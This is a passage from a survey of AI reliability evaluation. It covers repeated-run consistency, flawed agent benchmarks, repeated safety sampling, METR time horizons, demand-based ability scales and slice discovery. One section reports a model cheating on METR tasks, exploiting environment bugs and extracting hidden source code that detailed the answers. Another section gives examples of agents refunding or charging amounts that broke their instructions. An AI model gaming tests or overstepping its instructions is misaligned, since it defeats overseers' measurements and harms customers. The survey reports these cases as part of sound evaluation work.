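The agents may have tolerated faults partly because the test was gentle. In Rabanser and colleagues' pseudocode, the testing software retries a faulty call up to three times before the agent sees an error, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. If the experiments followed the pseudocode exactly, an error reached the agent on only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 2% of calls. The researchers acknowledge that the set of format changes was also limited.

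Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists examples from an earlier set of runs on the airline tasks. One agent refunded $200 for a delay, although its instructions set the amount at $100. Another charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000.

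### Flawed tasks and apparent inconsistency

A faulty benchmark can distort measures of reliability as well as accuracy. When Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all 50 airline tasks with results on the 26 verified ones, predictability and safety were better on the verified set for almost every agent, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong, which would explain the change in predictability.

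Ambiguous rules can make results vary more between runs. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, examined τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Its airline policy forbids changes to a basic economy flight but allows the customer to upgrade the cabin, and it doesn't say whether the flight can be changed after an upgrade. Some agents upgrade the ticket and change the flight, while others refuse. Either choice is defensible, but the answer key accepts only one. Cao found that such gaps affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. Over four runs by each of three models, the run-to-run variance on those seven tasks was 1.62 times the variance on the others. Removing the seven tasks raised GPT-5's success rate from 60.0% to 64.5% but raised the other two models' rates by less than a percentage point.

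The 1.62 probably overstates the effect of ambiguity alone. Cao counted a task as affected only if some agent had failed it, so the comparison group includes tasks that every model always solved, which have no variance. It is still plausible that ambiguity makes results less consistent, because an ambiguous rule lets the same agent pass on one run and fail on the next, whereas a wrong answer key makes a good agent fail every time. This difference may explain why Rabanser and colleagues saw no reliable change in consistency.

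Repairs to a benchmark can introduce new problems. τ³-bench, the next version, revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven that Cao identified. But it changed individual tasks and not the policy, and two tasks that depend on the same cabin-upgrade rule now have opposite correct answers. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a related benchmark with emotional customers, reviewed all 580 of its tasks by hand before release and found that 101 needed correction.

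### Nearly identical instructions

Small changes of wording also matter in tasks much simpler than the many-step ones in GAIA and τ-bench. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from IFEval, a benchmark of 541 instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as "at least 400 words". It expands each instruction into a group of ten similar prompts and counts a group as a success only if the model gets all ten right. The share of successful groups is called reliable@10. It differs from pass^10, which uses ten runs of the same prompt.

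Dong and colleagues tested 46 models. GPT-5 was the most reliable, yet its score fell by 18.3%, from 95.9% on the original instructions to about 78% on reliable@10. The largest fall was 61.8%, for the very small model Qwen3-0.6B. Rankings also changed, with Gemma-3-IT-27B rising from 17th on the original benchmark to 7th on reliable@10.

A model's score inevitably falls somewhat when it has to succeed ten times instead of once. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of success on every prompt, its reliable@10 would be 0.959¹⁰, or about 66%. Its actual score was higher, which suggests that its failures were concentrated in certain groups of prompts. Random variation between runs also lowers reliable@10, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

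The ten prompts in a group also don't all set the same task. Some are rephrasings, some add a further requirement that doesn't count towards the score, and some alter the original requirement, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". The last change can make the task harder. In a pilot experiment with the model Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues varied only the type of word limit and the number of words, and found that changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many cases fail. The most effective remedy they tried was to generate several answers and reject the bad ones, which exploits the gap between pass@k and pass^k. The small model Qwen3-4B outperformed Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest open model in the study, when it used this method.

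### Repeated safety tests

Safety tests often record a single response to each harmful request, though an attacker can ask again. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) sent about 225 prompts based on the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024 to four models, including GPT-4o. A shallow test collected three responses per prompt at temperature zero, and a deeper test collected 100 at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

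In the shallow test, 81.7% of model-prompt combinations produced no failures. Three of the models failed on roughly 7–11% of responses and the fourth on about 32%. In the deeper test, some models with similar benchmark scores differed by up to a factor of two in their probability of failure. For some prompts, a model refused on one run and complied on the next, even at temperature zero.

Three responses are too few because a prompt with a 5% chance of failure will look safe in three runs 86% of the time, but in 100 runs only 0.6% of the time. Broadwater also reports that failure probabilities rose as the number of samples increased. More sampling raises the share of prompts with at least one recorded failure and makes each estimated probability more precise, but it doesn't make any one response more dangerous.

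Part of the twofold difference may also come from the change in scoring. The benchmark gave half credit for refusals and partial compliance, whereas the deeper test measured the share of responses that failed. The study is a preprint by one researcher, and the models it tested are small or no longer new. Its evidence for repeating safety tests is stronger than its estimates for particular models.

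### Bias and variance

Statisticians have an older way to separate errors that recur from errors that come and go. They divide a predictor's error into bias, the error of its average prediction, and variance, the scatter of individual predictions around that average. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this division to repeated runs of the same AI model:

error = bias² + variance

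Error-incoherence is total variance divided by total error. It is 0 if every error is consistent and 1 if every error comes from variation between runs.

On a pass-or-fail task where a success counts as 1, a system that succeeds with probability p has a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). These add up to the error rate, 1 − p. The system that always fails on the same tenth of tasks has an error-incoherence of 0. The system that fails on any task one time in ten has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly use a version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Two other versions gave similar results.

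The experiments covered science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 samples per question. Across these tasks, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Such questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers reduced the effect of difficulty by splitting the runs on each question at the median amount of reasoning. The longer runs were much more incoherent than the shorter ones, although their accuracy was similar.

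In the Qwen3 family, larger models were less incoherent on easy questions and tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Incoherence tended to rise on hard questions because variance shrank more slowly than bias. Error-incoherence can rise even when a model makes fewer errors. In the pass-or-fail version, a system with the same success rate on every task has an error-incoherence equal to that rate, so improving from 90% to 99% raises its error-incoherence from 0.9 to 0.99.

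Averaging several answers reduces variance. With o4-mini on the science questions, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. Averaging often doesn't work for actions, since an agent can't, for example, issue a refund several times and average the results.

The experiments do not fully support Hägele and colleagues' conclusion that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The main measurements need a known correct answer, and the researchers believe the training objectives for their tasks were not meaningfully wrong. They acknowledge that bias could come to dominate as a model improves if developers have trained it towards the wrong objective. A model could also pursue one unwanted goal by different means on different runs, so its outcomes would vary even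 though its goal stayed the same.

### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Reliability is worth measuring separately from accuracy because two imperfect models with equal accuracy can differ in whether their failures are predictable enough to debug or guard against. One objection is that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a model with perfect accuracy, which would be perfectly consistent and could state 100% confidence without being overconfident. But they reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

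The objection has some force well before accuracy reaches 100%. For a system with overall accuracy a, outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)², and pass^k must lie between aᵏ and a. At 70% accuracy, consistency can be as low as 0.16, but at 99% it is at least 0.96. A 99% accurate system must also have a pass^5 between 95% and 99%, so two such systems can't differ much on that measure, but their pass^100 can be anywhere from 37% to 99%. Consistency therefore matters less for occasional use as accuracy improves, but a company that runs the same tasks thousands of times still needs to measure it. These bounds cover only repeated runs under the same conditions, so they don't limit how much results change when a request is paraphrased or how much harm the remaining errors do.

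Consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is a poor one, and an agent that tries different routes may find a better solution. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and suggest that users drop or reweight the metrics that don't suit their purpose.

The evidence that reliability has lagged behind accuracy is fairly narrow. The study used two benchmarks and only one harness for each, so another harness could give a different profile. With 26 τ-bench tasks, an accuracy of 80% can have a standard error of nearly eight points even after five runs of each task, because repeating a task adds no information if its outcome never changes. GPT-4o judged the safety violations, so its mistakes affect the safety scores. Reasoning models ran at their default settings while the others ran at temperature zero, which could make the reasoning models look less consistent.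 Temperature zero may also overstate the reliability users would get from the other models at the settings that give the best accuracy.

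## How error varies with difficulty and with what a task demands

Repeating a task can show that a system always fails on it, but not what makes the task hard or whether the system will fail on new tasks. To make such predictions, researchers relate the chance of success to properties of the task. The simplest version gives each task a single number, its difficulty.

### Success curves and time horizons

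A success curve plots a system's probability of success against the difficulty of the task. Researchers usually fit it with a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on easy tasks to near zero on hard ones:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − βd

Here p is the probability of success, d is the difficulty, α reflects the system's ability and β sets how steeply success falls as difficulty rises. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, or log odds. It is zero when p is 50%, which happens when d = α/β. The approach comes from item response theory, a set of methods for estimating students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions from the same test results.

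METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a system has a 50% chance of completing. METR sets d to the base-2 logarithm of the time a task takes a person, so each doubling of that time adds one unit of difficulty.

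The second version of METR's test suite, from January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times contractors with an average of about five years' experience on most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, it had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Each AI agent attempts every task six times.

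A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take human contractors, not how long an agent works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An established employee who already knew the project would probably also finish sooner than the contractors, who come to each task without background knowledge.

Task length also leaves much of the variation in success unexplained. METR looked at tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83% of cases, all of a system's runs on a task had the same outcome, whereas a statistical model that used only task length and treated the runs as independent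 predicted about 60%. Many of these failures are therefore systematic and must be due to something other than task length.

### The easy end of the curve

A 50% success rate is too low for work that nobody will check, so a manager might want to know the 95% horizon. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those two points determine the whole logistic curve. The log odds are 0 at 50% success, ln 4 ≈ 1.386 at 80% and ln 19 ≈ 2.944 at 95%. Since log odds change in a straight line with the logarithm of time, the step from 50% to 95% is 2.944/1.386 ≈ 2.124 times as long as the step from 50% to 80%:

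289/27 ≈ 10.7

10.7^2.124 ≈ 154

289/154 ≈ 1.9 minutes

By this arithmetic, a system that completes half of five-hour tasks reaches a 95% success rate only on tasks of about two minutes. The figure is a useful warning against treating a 50% horizon as the length of task one can safely delegate, but it is too unreliable to use as an estimate.

It changes a great deal with small changes in the fit. The same calculation gives 3.7 minutes for GPT-5, an older model with less than half the 50% horizon, from the 80% figure of 25 minutes that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes. After METR enlarged its suite in January 2026 and corrected a fitting mistake in March, Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was almost the same as at first, but its 80% horizon had risen from 27 to 49 minutes. That more than triples the extrapolated 95% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the revised values for several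 models, and the last column here extends them to 95%:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 95% horizon, by extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 5 minutes |

Opus 4.6 has by far the longest horizon at 50% and the shortest at 95%. This is more likely to be noise in the slopes than a real difference between the models. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 80% horizon runs from 21 to 105 minutes. If its 50% horizon is held at 4.9 hours, the extrapolated 95% horizon ranges from about 1 minute to 33 minutes across that interval. Nguyen and Fithian also report that curves with one slope shared by all the AI systems predict held-out results better on nearly every measure than curves with a separate slope for each. With a shared slope, the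 systems always rank the same at 95% as at 50%.

The straight line may also be the wrong shape. Nguyen and Fithian replaced it with a flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI systems is nearly flat between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, and close to a straight line elsewhere. The extrapolation for Opus 4.5 on the original suite runs from 27 minutes down to 2, almost exactly the flat range. If tasks in that range are about equally hard, the model's success rate should barely change across it, and the data don't show where it reaches 95%.

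METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It says that doing so would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues compared older and newer models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition and anagrams. The models did worse on tasks that people consider harder, but even the newer ones had no range of easy tasks on which they made no errors. Extending a logistic curve to shorter and shorter tasks, by contrast, assumes that sufficiently easy tasks are almost free of error. The newer models also often gave wrong answers where the older ones had avoided answering, and people who checked the answers accepted many of the wrong ones.

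Those models are several generations old, but later work still finds failures on easy tasks. In the study by Dong and colleagues described earlier, even GPT-5 sometimes failed on slight variations of simple instructions. The flat stretch in METR's data suggests something similar, since a task that takes a person 3 minutes is hardly safer to delegate than one that takes 25. Users can't rely on an agent's confidence to identify these failures, because that confidence often doesn't distinguish successes from failures.

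### The long end of the curve

At the other end, METR's suite has few tasks that the best systems fail. METR warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the human completion times for the long ones are more often guesses. In March 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

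The choice of tasks also affects the result, even when the model stays the same. When METR (2026) moved to the larger suite, its estimates rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.5, but fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4.

Scoring made an even larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI gave METR to test in June 2026. The model often cheated, by METR's definition: it exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task ruled out. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

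| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The standard method still makes the most sense for a user who wants the job done as specified, because a program that passes its tests by reading the answers is useless. But when a model cheats, the attempt doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly, so 11.3 hours may understate its ability.

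On November 20, 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press report that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks about a working week long and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

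Models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) may explain part of the gap, because it is easiest to apply where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics.

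Adding longer tasks may not fix the scale. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the relationship between human time and AI difficulty to stay roughly linear beyond the present range. It could flatten again, and a large jump in the time horizon would then reflect only a small improvement. They also found that their estimates of general ability, which don't convert difficulty back into hours, matched METR's published horizons almost exactly after rescaling. METR's chart may therefore measure progress well even if hours are not quite the right unit.

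### Length and kind of work

OpenAI's internal figures suggest that the kind of work can matter more than its length. In October 2026 the company's coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Success rates differed by 11 points between those two lengths, but by as much as 54 points between kinds of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models for users.

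These rates are also far below what METR's chart might lead a reader to expect. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of the tasks AI can handle in real research. He attributes this partly to how tasks are selected, since benchmarks that a program can score favour clear-cut problems over messy ones.

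The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and the company warns that their choices may have changed as the agents improved. If they now give agents harder work, a fixed set of tasks would show faster progress than the tasks they choose. METR doesn't claim that its horizons apply to other work. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, and it has found that agents do substantially worse under holistic scoring than under automatic tests. Naam's evidence is a good reason not to plan staffing around METR's horizons, but it doesn't show that METR has mismeasured performance on its own tasks.

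### Eighteen kinds of demand

If tasks of the same length can differ so much, it may help to describe each task by several demands. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) do this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, using a method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). *Nature* published the work in April 2026. They argue that an average score on an ordinary benchmark does little to predict how a model will do on any one question. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, but that figure gives the same forecast for an easy problem as for a very hard one.

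ADeLe starts with 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two, atypicality and volume, cover features that can make a task harder without requiring more thought or knowledge. Each scale has a rubric that describes the levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+ and gives three example questions per level.

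In a classic test of social understanding, which the researchers use as an example, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look. This task might rate level 4 for understanding minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle about what follows from "all A are B, some B are C" could rate level 4 for logic but 0 for understanding minds.

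The two extra scales, atypicality and volume, deal with common distortions in benchmarks. Atypicality measures how unusual a question is, because a model may answer a familiar one from memory. Volume accounts for questions that bundle many small tasks. A model that gets 98% of simple additions right will get all ten in a set right only 82% of the time, although no single addition is harder. A separate measure, unguessability, runs from 0 to 100 and accounts for the chance of guessing the right answer to a multiple-choice question.

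A language model then applies the rubrics to existing benchmarks. In the published version, it produced 289,944 ratings for 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. The researchers compared the model's ratings with people's to check that the rubrics were clear.

To profile an AI system, an evaluator runs it on the rated questions and plots a success curve for each of the 18 scales. Each curve yields an ability level, much as METR's curve yields a time horizon. Suppose a system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a new task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, because the task demands level 4 of the second ability and the system has only level 2. A one-dimensional scale might miss this, since the system's abilities add up to more than the task's demands. The comparison also gives a reason for the failure and suggests reducing that demand as a remedy.

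In profiles of 15 language models, knowledge depended mainly on model size. Models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer did better on logic and mathematics and, more surprisingly, on understanding minds and social situations. The ratings also showed that many benchmarks lacked questions at some levels of the ability they were supposed to measure, or made substantial demands on other abilities.

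Besides comparing levels, the researchers trained a separate program, called an assessor, for each AI system. It uses a question's demand levels to estimate the probability that the system will answer correctly. The researchers tested the assessors in distribution, on new questions from familiar tasks, and out of distribution, on tasks and whole benchmarks left out of the training data. The assessors predicted better than two kinds of predictor that work directly from the text, one using embeddings (numerical summaries of the text) and the other a fine-tuned language model. Their advantage was largest out of distribution. Those results matter more to a company with a new kind of work, because a predictor trained on text can do well on familiar tasks by learning what each task looks like.

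Some of the extra predictive power comes from features such as a question's length or its number of possible answers, rather than from a better account of ability. Zhou and colleagues expect atypicality, volume and unguessability to account for a large part of what makes success predictable.

ADeLe's other limits are mostly practical. Its ratings depend on the language model that applies the rubrics, and they would have to be calibrated on a human population to show what share of people could meet a given demand. Each new system has to answer the questions before it can be profiled. The top level is open-ended, so two questions rated 5+ may differ greatly in difficulty, and this matters more as models improve. The questions also come from conventional benchmarks, and Zhou and colleagues regard interactive work as a further problem, so an assessor that predicts exam answers well may not predict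 whether an agent will complete a six-hour programming job.

### One ability or many

ADeLe's 18 scales seem excessive if one number can describe most of the differences between models. The studies discussed in the first section found that a single component accounts for most of the variance in benchmark scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation, relies on the same pattern when it uses a form of item response theory to combine many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model also gives each AI system a single ability score, and it fits METR's software tasks well.

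Those who favour several dimensions can point to OpenAI's success rates of 79% and 25% on two kinds of work. But this doesn't contradict the existence of a strong general factor, because the two findings concern different comparisons. A general factor describes how models differ from one another. Uneven performance describes how one model's results differ from task to task. Take three imaginary models with these error rates:

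| Model | Coding | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% |
| B | 10% | 50% |
| C | 5% | 40% |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.98, so a single factor would account for about 99% of the variance in standardised scores. Yet model C, the best at both, fails eight times as often on judgement as on coding. The general factor is enough for a buyer to choose among the three models, but a buyer who has chosen C needs the separate error rates to decide which work to give it.

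The general factor also depends on which models and tests go into the analysis, an objection Zhou and colleagues raise to factor analysis in general. If every developer trains its models on similar data and aims at the same benchmarks, scores on different benchmarks will rise together even if the underlying abilities are distinct. A developer that concentrated on one field could weaken the correlation. ADeLe's levels don't depend on a comparison group, because each rating comes from a written rubric. But its 18 scales are moderately correlated across questions, so a shorter list might predict nearly as well.

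### Jagged performance

People often call AI performance "jagged" when a system does well on one task and badly on another that looks equally easy. Dell'Acqua and colleagues popularised the term in 2023 with *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a field experiment with management consultants. AI assistance substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks but made it worse on others that seemed similar. The experiment measured people working with AI, so the harm came from both the system's errors and the consultants' failure to catch them.

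Jaggedness is costly mainly because users can't see it, according to Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. He compares an AI system to a bridge. Its pylons are tasks that the system knows how to do, and the planks between them sag more when the gap is wide. Suppose half the gaps are 2 metres and half are 8 metres. The average gap is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the wide ones, so the average gap underfoot is

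0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

A user who could tolerate an average of up to 6 metres would wrongly accept the bridge based on the first figure. Statisticians call this effect the inspection paradox.

In the full model, tasks lie along a line and the correct answer varies randomly from one point to the next. The system knows the answers at scattered points and interpolates between them. For a task at x between known points a and b, the expected squared error is

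(x − a)(b − x)/(b − a)

The error is zero at each known point and largest in the middle of the gap between two neighboring points. Its average over a gap is one sixth of the gap's length. If the known points fall at random with density λ, the average gap is 1/λ. But a randomly placed task is more likely to land in a long gap than a short one, so the gap it lands in has an average length of 2/λ. Users therefore experience an average error of 1/(3λ), twice the 1/(6λ) obtained by weighting every gap equally.

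Doubling λ, which Gans uses to represent a larger or better-trained model, halves both figures but leaves their ratio the same, so errors become smaller but remain just as unevenly spread. A user who knows where the gaps are can use the system only where it is reliable, and may find it valuable even when its average performance is too poor for anyone else. Predictors such as ADeLe's could provide some of this knowledge, which can otherwise take a long time to acquire.

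The inspection paradox applies more narrowly than the bridge suggests. It makes users' experience differ from benchmark results only if the benchmark gives too little weight to the poorly covered areas. A test that draws tasks at random from a user's actual work will land in the long gaps as often as the user does. Developers also tend to train models most heavily on the requests they expect, whereas in Gans's model the known points fall without regard to demand. If coverage is best where use is heaviest, users could meet fewer errors than Gans's model predicts. Gans offers the model as a simplified account of the economics and doesn't fit it to any real system's errors.

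In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) looks for a cause inside the network. He trained small neural networks on an artificial game in which he could calculate the right answer for every input. In each round, a network receives four records, each of which puts a weight in one of five slots. Only the total in the first slot matters. A total of 12 or less switches a hidden mode off, a total of 24 or more switches it on, and anything in between leaves it unchanged. The mode then determines the probabilities for the next round, and the network has to predict them. To do this well, it must extract the relevant information from the weights and retain information from earlier rounds.

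On ordinary sequences the networks were almost perfect, with an average error less than a thirtieth of the limit Tsiokos had set for a pass. But on some sequences he built to test their memory, the predicted probabilities were off by about 0.25. That is the full difference between the predictions for the two modes, as if the network had the mode completely wrong. The networks also tended to misread boards (sets of four records) whose first-slot total was close to 12 or 24. A total of 12 is no harder than a total of 8 for a person who can add, so people would not have found these cases by looking for what seems hard to them.

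Tsiokos then examined what the networks had learned about the slots. A simple classifier could read the first slot's total from a network's internal state with 97–98% accuracy, but the other four totals with only 5–10% accuracy. Training on the final prediction had taught the networks the one total the task needed and little about the rest. This could explain why a system that seems to understand a subject fails when a new question depends on a part of it that earlier tasks never required.

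Better information about the totals reduced the errors but did not always eliminate them. When Tsiokos trained a network to calculate the totals and connected the result to its predictions, the number of misread boards fell by a factor of between 1.3 and 17. When a network was given exact totals, it misread at most two boards if each possible total had its own input, but between 10 and 317 if the totals were supplied as ordinary numbers. Further training on the prediction task could also make a network worse at calculating the totals, and a single update was enough to make an exact calculation inexact. Tsiokos has no explanation for some of the prediction failures that remained even with exact totals. His networks are tiny compared with a language model, and he leaves open whether larger systems fail for the same reasons.

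## Finding patterns in failures already recorded

Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5 whether London or Montreal is further north, and it wrongly answered Montreal. Perhaps the model associates cold places with the north. A second error fits that idea. When asked which way someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go, GPT-5 wrongly answered "South". Ulaanbaatar, the capital of Mongolia, has far colder winters than Paris but lies slightly further south.

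Two wrong answers are weak evidence of a failure mode. With thousands of recorded errors, researchers can search for patterns systematically. ADeLe and similar methods start from a list of demands written in advance, whereas a search through recorded errors can reveal a pattern nobody had thought of.

### Slice discovery

An error slice is a slice on which a system does markedly worse than it does on average. Slice discovery looks for error slices in four steps:

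1. Represent each case by an embedding, so that similar cases have similar numbers.
2. Group the cases so that each group contains similar cases on which the system makes similar errors.
3. Describe each group in words, such as "land birds photographed over water".
4. Check the description by collecting fresh cases that fit it and measuring the error rate on them.

Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues published in 2022, finds error slices in collections of images, and researchers still use it as a point of comparison. It represents each image with CLIP, a model that places images and matching captions close together, then groups images that look alike and that the system being tested gets wrong in similar ways. Because CLIP puts text and images in the same space, Domino can describe a group with phrases that lie near it.

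*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) tested Domino on four image datasets with known error slices. In one, Waterbirds, most land birds appear over land and most waterbirds over water, so the known slices are birds on the unusual background. For each known slice, the researchers found the best-matching Domino group and looked at its ten most typical images. When the system under study was an ordinary neural network, 44% to 75% of those images belonged to the known slice, depending on the dataset.

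The groups as a whole were much less pure. On Waterbirds, 53% of the ten most typical images belonged to the known slice, but only 5% of all the images in the matched groups did. One reason is that Domino's groups include images the system classified correctly. Someone who inspected only the typical images would greatly overestimate how coherent the groups are.

Domino's descriptions can also be confusing. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) gives "a photo of skiing at sandal" as an example of what such methods produce.

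### Starting from concepts or from a person's judgement

HiBug2 avoids nonsensical descriptions by choosing the terms of description before grouping the images. A GPT model lists attributes that might cause errors, such as the lighting, the background or whether something hides part of the object. The program tags every image for each attribute and measures the tested model's performance on every combination of tags that covers at least ten images. Adding a tag to a combination can't increase the number of images it covers, so once a combination covers fewer than ten, the program can skip all the longer combinations that contain it. Chen and colleagues report about 500 distinct error slices for CLIP in image classification.

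Konforti and colleagues' method, CB-SLICE, describes groups of errors using the system's own intermediate predictions. It works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts such as "lake background" and then use only those predictions to choose an answer. A researcher can change one predicted concept and see how much the answer changes. CB-SLICE keeps the concepts with the largest effects, groups the errors by the predicted values of those concepts, and describes each group by the concepts that most strongly determine which cases belong to it.

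In one group, the model had mistaken land birds for waterbirds and wrongly predicted that they were medium-sized. The size error helps explain the mistake, because about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds. A water background alone doesn't explain it, because the model correctly classified about 80% of land birds over water.

On the four datasets, 78% to 100% of the ten most typical images in the matched CB-SLICE groups belonged to the known slices. This comparison favours CB-SLICE, because its lists of concepts included the features that defined many of those slices, such as the background. CB-SLICE can't describe a failure using a concept that isn't on its lists, and most AI systems aren't concept bottleneck models.

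Zhang and colleagues propose active slice discovery, in which a person says whether particular cases belong to the same slice. The program chooses the cases with the least certain classifications, so that each answer is as informative as possible. The researchers tested the method on online comments, using the dataset's existing labels in place of a person's answers. For a slice called "disagree", the best classifier reached 85.8% accuracy on test comments after training on 250 of the 12,504 available labels.

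The saving in labour is large, but the accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what share of comments belonged to the slice. If a fifth did, a program that always answered "no" would be 80% accurate. People had defined the slices beforehand, so the experiment shows how little labour a program needs to learn the boundaries of a known slice, but not whether it can find an unknown one.

### Comparing two models word by word

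Much of what language models write has no single correct answer, so errors are hard to count. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, instead look for contexts in which one model predicts the next word of an existing text better than another. They represent each word by an embedding of its context and the probability each model gave the word.

A sparse autoencoder then learns 3,000 features from about 80 million words. This neural network rewrites each list of numbers as a combination of a few features. For each feature, the researchers collect up to 50 words that express it most strongly, and they keep the group if the models' probabilities differ enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a description of each remaining group and checks it in a second round. The researchers then correct or discard bad descriptions.

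The results show that an average can hide large differences between models. The chat version of the small model Llama 2 7B predicted the text considerably worse overall than the original version, but it did better in 17 of the 26 groups where the two models differed, including some common phrases and grammatical constructions. Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size had nearly equal overall scores, yet comparing them produced more distinct groups than any other comparison.

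### Labelling the cause of each failure

A slice shows where a system fails but not why. Two models can miss the same mathematics problem for different reasons, one by misreading the question and the other by making an arithmetic mistake. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines the models' responses as well as the questions.

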